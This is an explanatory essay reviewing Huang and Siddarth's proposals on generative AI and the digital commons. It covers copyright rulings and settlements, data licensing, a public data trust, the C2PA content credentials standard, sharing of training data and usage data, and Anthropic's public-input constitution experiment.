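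Individual ownership of data would go further by requiring companies to pay each person for the right to use their data. This would tie payment to contribution, but much public data has no identifiable owner. Dozens of people may have edited a single Wikipedia paragraph over ten years, some of them anonymously. Payment by quantity would also reward people for spending more time online. Huang and Siddarth argue that even if every contributor were paid, nobody would be looking after the quality of the commons as a whole.

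Retraining might help people who have already lost work to AI, though it is not really a payment for data. Huang and Siddarth doubt that anyone can predict which skills to teach, and they suggest that broader economic reforms and welfare programmes may work better.

### What the courts decided and who got paid

Two federal rulings in California in June 2025 mostly matched the prediction about fair use. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors who sued had not shown that its model would harm the market for their books. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would often be illegal, so other authors could still win with better evidence.

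However, the first appeals court ruling, issued by the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in September 2026, rejected a fair use defence. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. The court saw the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

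The ruling does little to disprove Huang and Siddarth's prediction, which was about generative models. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that ROSS's tool was not generative and that it competed more directly with the original product than the models in the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The more direct competition favoured Thomson Reuters, but headnotes are less creative than novels, so writers of more creative work may have a stronger claim to protection.

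The ruling also illustrates the risk of overly strict copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. Anyone can freely use judges' opinions in the United States, but copyright in a headnote that closely follows an opinion could make it riskier to restate public law.

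The largest payment so far came from a dispute over piracy. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could train on books but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies, and the company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The Rio Times (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covers about 480,000 books, and authors and publishers share roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. To qualify, a book needed a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which few blog posts and hardly any forum answers have.

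Licensing deals have mostly paid the owners of websites and archives, not the people who wrote the material. In its 2024 IPO filing, Reddit said it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that some AI companies have sought exclusive contracts, which keep the material from their competitors.

Huang and Siddarth were therefore largely right about who would benefit from copyright and licensing, though individual authors did receive money from the Anthropic settlement. Their forecast about standard contract clauses is harder to check because most publishing contracts are private. Downes's worry that a new bargain would favour institutions also looks reasonable, since the money went mainly to those who already owned something they could sell or sue over.

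### A public data trust

Chan and colleagues proposed a public trust for training data as a way to bargain for everyone else. In a trust, trustees manage an asset for other people and must act in those people's interest. Chan and colleagues wanted a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, to set up the trust. They name Huang and Siddarth's paper as the closest work to their own.

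The trust would do its own web scraping, then clean and document the data. It would also ask users of sites that forbid scraping to opt in, and would gather the human judgements that developers use for fine-tuning. The law might require large platforms to hand over their users' data. Commercial developers would license the collection for a percentage of the revenue from their models. Part of the money would support the commons, for example through grants for artists. Chan and colleagues compare this with Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs, which supports Canadian artists.

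A 1% royalty would raise no more money than a 1% tax, but the trust could also set conditions. For example, it could require outside audits of a model, or limit how fast customers can generate text so that low-quality material is harder to mass-produce.

The arrangement would work only if developers used the trust's data and no other web data. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to check this. The trust could hide secret pairs of phrases in its data, so that a model trained on it would respond to the first phrase with the second. But a developer could pass this test by training on both the trust's data and its own, so the trust would also ask for copies of the model saved at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. The trust would then repeat parts of the training to see whether it got nearly the same result. The company whose computers ran the finished model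 could confirm that it was the one the trust had checked.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They don't know whether hidden phrases can work reliably, escape detection and leave the model's performance unharmed. Repeating all the training would be extremely expensive, and repeating only part of it would not rule out cheating. If only the developer has a copy of a model and runs it on its own computers, the trust can do little to confirm which model it is. Small teams could also scrape the web unnoticed, though Chan and colleagues were mainly concerned with large companies.

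The more basic difficulty is getting developers to join. Chan and colleagues thought a ban on scraping would be impractical and would harm researchers and archives. They hoped some companies would join to get well-documented data and lower legal risk, or a label like the Fair Trade mark, but they expected some regulation to be necessary. The 2025 rulings make joining voluntarily less attractive, because a company that can legally train on scraped data has less reason to pay for a licence. A law could still require developers to get the trust's permission for commercial training, but passing it would take considerable political support.

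Chan and colleagues also warned that the trust would lose bargaining power if models learned to produce good training data themselves, so they recommended setting it up early. Developers now rely much more on generated data, so a trust founded today would start with less bargaining power than one founded in 2023.

Finally, companies might lobby or corrupt the trustees, and a government that funded the trust might pressure it to release private data or remove embarrassing facts. Chan and colleagues suggest using some of the royalties to make the trust less dependent on the government, but its budget would then grow with the sales of the companies it is meant to hold to account.

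## The three governance proposals and their reception

Levies, lawsuits and licences mostly concern payment for data that AI companies have used. Huang and Siddarth propose that the companies also help fund a body that monitors generative models, share data with the public, and give a stake to people who supply fine-tuning data. They began from the hypothesis that data is "a high-value lever of governance", because developers need so much of it and depend on other people to produce it.

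Huang and Siddarth also state which of their seven risks each proposal would reduce. None of the three covers the last risk, unpredictable harm from highly capable systems.

### A consortium for monitoring and standards

Under the first proposal, AI companies would join a consortium that monitors the effects of generative models, audits the models, sets standards and builds shared tools. Members would pay for it. If they are unwilling, Huang and Siddarth suggest funding it with public money or a data dividend.

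Member companies would get tools they would otherwise have to build alone, and a say in standards they may have to follow anyway. The public would get evidence about effects that hardly anyone had studied in 2023. But a company benefits from a less polluted web whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Huang and Siddarth also warn of capture, in which the largest companies use the consortium to serve their own interests. Suppose the consortium requires a $2 million audit before a model can carry its seal of approval. The audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $4 million half. Even if the large members voted for the audit for good reasons, it would still protect them from competition.

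The model for this proposal was the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies founded in 2021. There is no documented sign that the paper influenced the coalition's later work.

C2PA publishes a standard called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a record to a file, stating what made the file and how someone has edited it. The software also computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the right software can check who signed the record and whether the fingerprint still matches. The match fails if a website compresses the picture after signing. A website can also delete the record, so a picture without credentials may have come from a person or a machine.

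The coalition says it has grown quickly. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard, and it had begun certifying products a few months earlier. In October the British government announced that it would trial the standard on some of its own material. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes the trial.

Credentials are still very rare on the pictures people see. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, checks images from websites around the world, many of them news sites. The IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that in mid-2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had credentials, and four of those 15 were on the IPTC's own site.

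Social media platforms have done better, from a low start. In October 2025 the online publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a repeat of the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* highlights one encouraging result from the repeat test. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so the system can work when the generator marks a file and the platform reads the mark.

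Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that the company did not seem to add credentials to pictures from its own generator. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam have passed or prepared rules on AI labels.

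The coalition's structure makes capture possible. Steering seats are by invitation, according to C2PA (2025), and the Linux Foundation charter requires steering and general members to join that foundation and sponsor the project. The 11 steering members on C2PA's *Membership* page include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that the steering committee is also the governing authority for certification, so some companies help govern a programme that assesses products like their own.

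On the other hand, the standard is open and outsiders have had some influence. The human rights group WITNESS took part in the work, and its *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* recommends including civil society in standards bodies and continuing to oversee standards after publication. The failures auditors have found so far look more like neglect than capture, since members have not fully implemented a standard they helped to write.

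C2PA also does only part of what Huang and Siddarth wanted from a consortium. It sets a standard and certifies products, but journalists did much of the checking. Indicator ran audits, and Washington Post reporters posted a video from OpenAI's generator Sora on eight platforms, in a test reproduced in the AI Incident Database. None of the platforms kept the video's credentials, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video came from AI.

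A consortium that audits models could in principle also test them for dangerous abilities, which would partly address the missing seventh risk. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for that kind of work. It is separate from C2PA and has little to do with the commons.

### Sharing data from training and use

Huang and Siddarth's second proposal is that AI companies contribute high-quality data to a shared repository that protects privacy. This could be data they used to train their models, or data from deployment, such as what people ask a model to do. The contributions could be required by law or become customary.

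Researchers could study questions such as AI's effect on jobs, one of Huang and Siddarth's main reasons for wanting the data. Small developers would get material they could not collect themselves. The contributing companies would benefit least, gaining only access to one another's data and some goodwill. Competitors could learn from usage records what a company's customers want, so each company has good reason to share as little as it can, or only what it no longer needs.

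Privacy is the other difficulty. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and deleting names may not hide their identity if a conversation mentions a rare job in a small town. However, a repository doesn't have to hand out copies. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, describe Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, which gives researchers with a permit aggregated data inside a secure computing environment. An AI repository could work the same way, though small developers could not train a model on aggregated data.

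Tarkowski and Warso also found that companies were releasing major commercial models without even basic information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers must name large public datasets, give the amount of data in broad ranges, and state whether they used licensed material, their users' data or text from other models. They must also list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, though a lighter rule applies to small companies. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

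If a developer scraped 50,000 domains, the list would therefore name the 5,000 that supplied the most data. It would probably include Wikipedia, but the owner of a small blog probably couldn't tell from it whether the blog had been scraped. The summary partly meets Huang and Siddarth's request for standardised disclosure, but it adds no data to the commons. The European Parliament added the duty in 2023 largely to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and there is no record that the paper influenced the decision.

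Some usage data has also become public. In February 2025 Anthropic started its Economic Index, which uses software to sort conversations with its chatbot Claude by work task. Anthropic releases the totals for anyone to download. Huang had joined the company by then and co-wrote the first report, although this doesn't show that the 2023 proposal led to the index.

WildChat, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI and academic colleagues, is closer to a shared repository. The researchers offered people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to share their conversations, and published about a million conversations in 2024. However, they had to collect this data again themselves rather than get it from an AI company's records.

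| | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Types of data, main datasets, largest scraped domains | The data itself, individual pages, most small sites |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | How often people use Claude for different tasks | The conversations behind the totals |
| WildChat | The text of about a million conversations | How typical customers and businesses use the product |

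Anthropic's Economic Index serves Huang and Siddarth's economic purpose fairly well. Economists can use it to track which occupations are adopting AI, but they have to trust how Anthropic classifies the conversations, and Anthropic decides what to count and whether to continue the index. The repository Huang and Siddarth proposed, with contributions from many companies, still has no close counterpart.

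### A stake for people who supply fine-tuning data

The third proposal would give people who supply feedback or fine-tuning data a share in the resulting product, or a say in how the company runs it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* gives the example of people who provide niche data and co-own what a company sells using that data.

Fine-tuning data is a more promising basis for ownership than the web pages used in the main training. A developer can leave out almost any single page, but a company that wants a reliable legal assistant needs lawyers to correct its answers, and it knows who they are. Huang and Siddarth consider several forms:

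- **User credits.** People whose feedback improves a model earn credits from the company that runs it.
- **Expert groups.** Specialists such as doctors or lawyers provide data together in return for a stake.
- **Fiduciary intermediaries.** An organisation with a legal duty to act for the contributors negotiates with the developer, much as the trustees of a data trust would.
- **Artists' collectives.** Artists pool their work to adapt an image generator, and share control of it and the income.

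The developer would get better data, and contributors who care whether the product succeeds. But it can usually buy the same data without giving up ownership. Chan and colleagues note that developers typically hire crowdworkers or pay specialist suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, so a lawyer who asks for shares has to compete with them. The lawyer also has to compete with feedback from models. Chan and colleagues cite research by Bai and colleagues in which such feedback made another model more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone did.

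It is also hard to decide who belongs to the community that would hold the stake. Fia and van Maanen observe in *Through thick and thin* (2025) that writers on data commons rely heavily on the idea of community but have paid far less attention to what it means. The answer is sometimes fairly clear, as with Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit that Tarkowski and Warso describe. It collected donated voice recordings, built a language model for educational apps and wrote a licence that keeps the data under communal control. An artists' collective is a harder case. If 500 artists adapt an image generator, they build on a model trained on millions of other people's pictures. Unless those people also get a share, the reward goes only to the artists who contributed last.

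Dividing the shares is difficult even within a known group. Equal shares give someone who corrected ten answers as much as someone who corrected 10,000, while payment per answer encourages people to rush. A company could try to pay each person for their effect on the model, but contributions overlap. Suppose a model scores 60 on a test, and either of two lawyers' corrections would raise the score to 70, but using both sets would raise it no further. Removing either lawyer's work leaves the score at 70, so each seems to have contributed nothing, although together they added ten points.

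One solution is to average each person's effect over every order in which people could join, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. Whichever lawyer comes first adds ten points and the other adds none, so each gets credit for five. But 30 contributors can form 2^30 possible groups, or about a billion, and an exact calculation would require a model for each, so in practice a company would have to estimate. Allocating votes raises similar questions, because one vote per person would not account for effort, and votes in proportion to data could give a few prolific contributors control.

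The closest test was an experiment that Huang, Siddarth and others at the Collective Intelligence Project ran with Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic uses "constitution" to mean a list of written principles for a model's behaviour. During training, the model compares possible answers and picks the one that better follows a principle, and these choices replace some of the human feedback. Anthropic's employees had compiled the existing constitution, and the experiment was meant to find out what the public would write.

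About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions, took part through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement. They could propose rules or vote on other people's, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted them into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers looked for statements with support in both. Each statement's score was roughly the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, while one with 60% in each scores 0.36, even though the average support is the same. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training.

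Only about half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people who tried them rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. So the public could write workable rules without an obvious loss in quality, at least for a small model.

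However, participants got no shares or continuing vote. They had a say as members of the public, whether or not they had supplied training data. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but the company was free to choose which ideas to use. It wrote the much longer constitution published in January 2026 largely in-house. The experiment is clearly connected to the 2023 paper through the people involved, but it tested public participation without testing ownership.

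In the same month that Anthropic published those results, the Collective Intelligence Project helped Creative Commons consult its own community about AI training. Participants fell into three main camps. One wanted Creative Commons to concentrate on its core mission and support AI in the public interest, another wanted it to act as a watchdog, and the third wanted a way to share benefits when openly licensed works contribute to commercial models. Creative Commons then adopted seven principles, one of which is that the benefits should be "broadly shared among all contributors". Creative Commons did not settle how to calculate or pay anyone's share.

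### How readers used the paper

Readers paid much more attention to the risks Huang and Siddarth described than to their proposals. Open Future's February 2023 notice is mostly one long quotation, in which Huang and Siddarth say that the profits from models may go to the companies instead of enriching the commons. The notice mentions the three proposals but does not describe them. The P2P Foundation's wiki page *How Generative AI May Undermine and Enclose the Digital Commons* reprints the paper's abstract, including the proposals, but the page's title and the discussion that follows the abstract are about the risks.

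Chan and colleagues cited the paper in March 2023 on the danger of the commons decaying, then proposed their public data trust. They did not examine Huang and Siddarth's proposals in detail, but part of their argument is that "no existing alternative effectively addresses the power imbalance" between developers and the public. This is a fair objection to a consortium that companies can decline to join, but a weaker one to Huang and Siddarth's idea of requiring companies to share data.

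*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* follows a similar pattern, citing Huang and Siddarth once, for the claim that developers often fail to return value to the commons. Twenty-four researchers and practitioners, including people from the Wikimedia Foundation, Mozilla and Hugging Face, wrote it after a workshop at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The workshop group mainly argues that the commons is a practice, which they call "commoning", and should not be treated as a stock of material for others to extract. An online archive survives because people describe, correct and look after its contents. Developers should therefore respect these communities' social norms as well as their licences. For example, technical signals should let a site admit search engines and web archives while refusing AI crawlers. The group also asks whether the organisations behind the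 commons are in effect subsidising AI companies. It is wary of simple repayment because a commons often has no single owner who could accept the money. Huang and Siddarth's third proposal has the same problem unless the contributors have already formed a group.

The complaint about unreturned value was still being made in 2026, when *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* called the money flowing back to the people who built the commons "a pittance", in the low billions of dollars, compared with the trillions AI companies hope to earn. The paper also gives the industry's best reply, that AI adds new material to the commons, including important mathematical results.

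The proposals probably attracted less attention than the diagnosis because they were only sketches. A writer can cite the diagnosis in a sentence, but anyone adopting the third proposal would first have to work out who gets a share and how large.

Tarkowski and Warso's white paper, which Open Future published in March 2024, offers more practical guidance. It cites another article that Siddarth co-wrote but not the 2023 paper, even though Open Future had announced that paper. Fia and van Maanen's later article lists the white paper in its references but also omits Huang and Siddarth's paper.

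The white paper sets out six principles for people who manage datasets. They should share as much as they can within necessary limits, document the data, respect the choices of the people it comes from, protect the commons, maintain quality, and set up a trusted institution in which the community takes part. Several of these resemble Huang and Siddarth's ideas about disclosure, returning value and intermediaries. But Huang and Siddarth's proposals mostly depend on AI companies cooperating, while a library or a language community can adopt much of Tarkowski and Warso's advice on its own.

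Open licences cannot easily return value to the commons on their own. Some require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms, but Tarkowski and Warso warn that this condition may not carry over to a model trained on the work. One of their examples, Wikimedia Enterprise, avoids this problem by charging large commercial users for a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's content, which remains free to copy. Customers pay for the service, so they don't need to agree on what any editor's work is worth. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among these customers.
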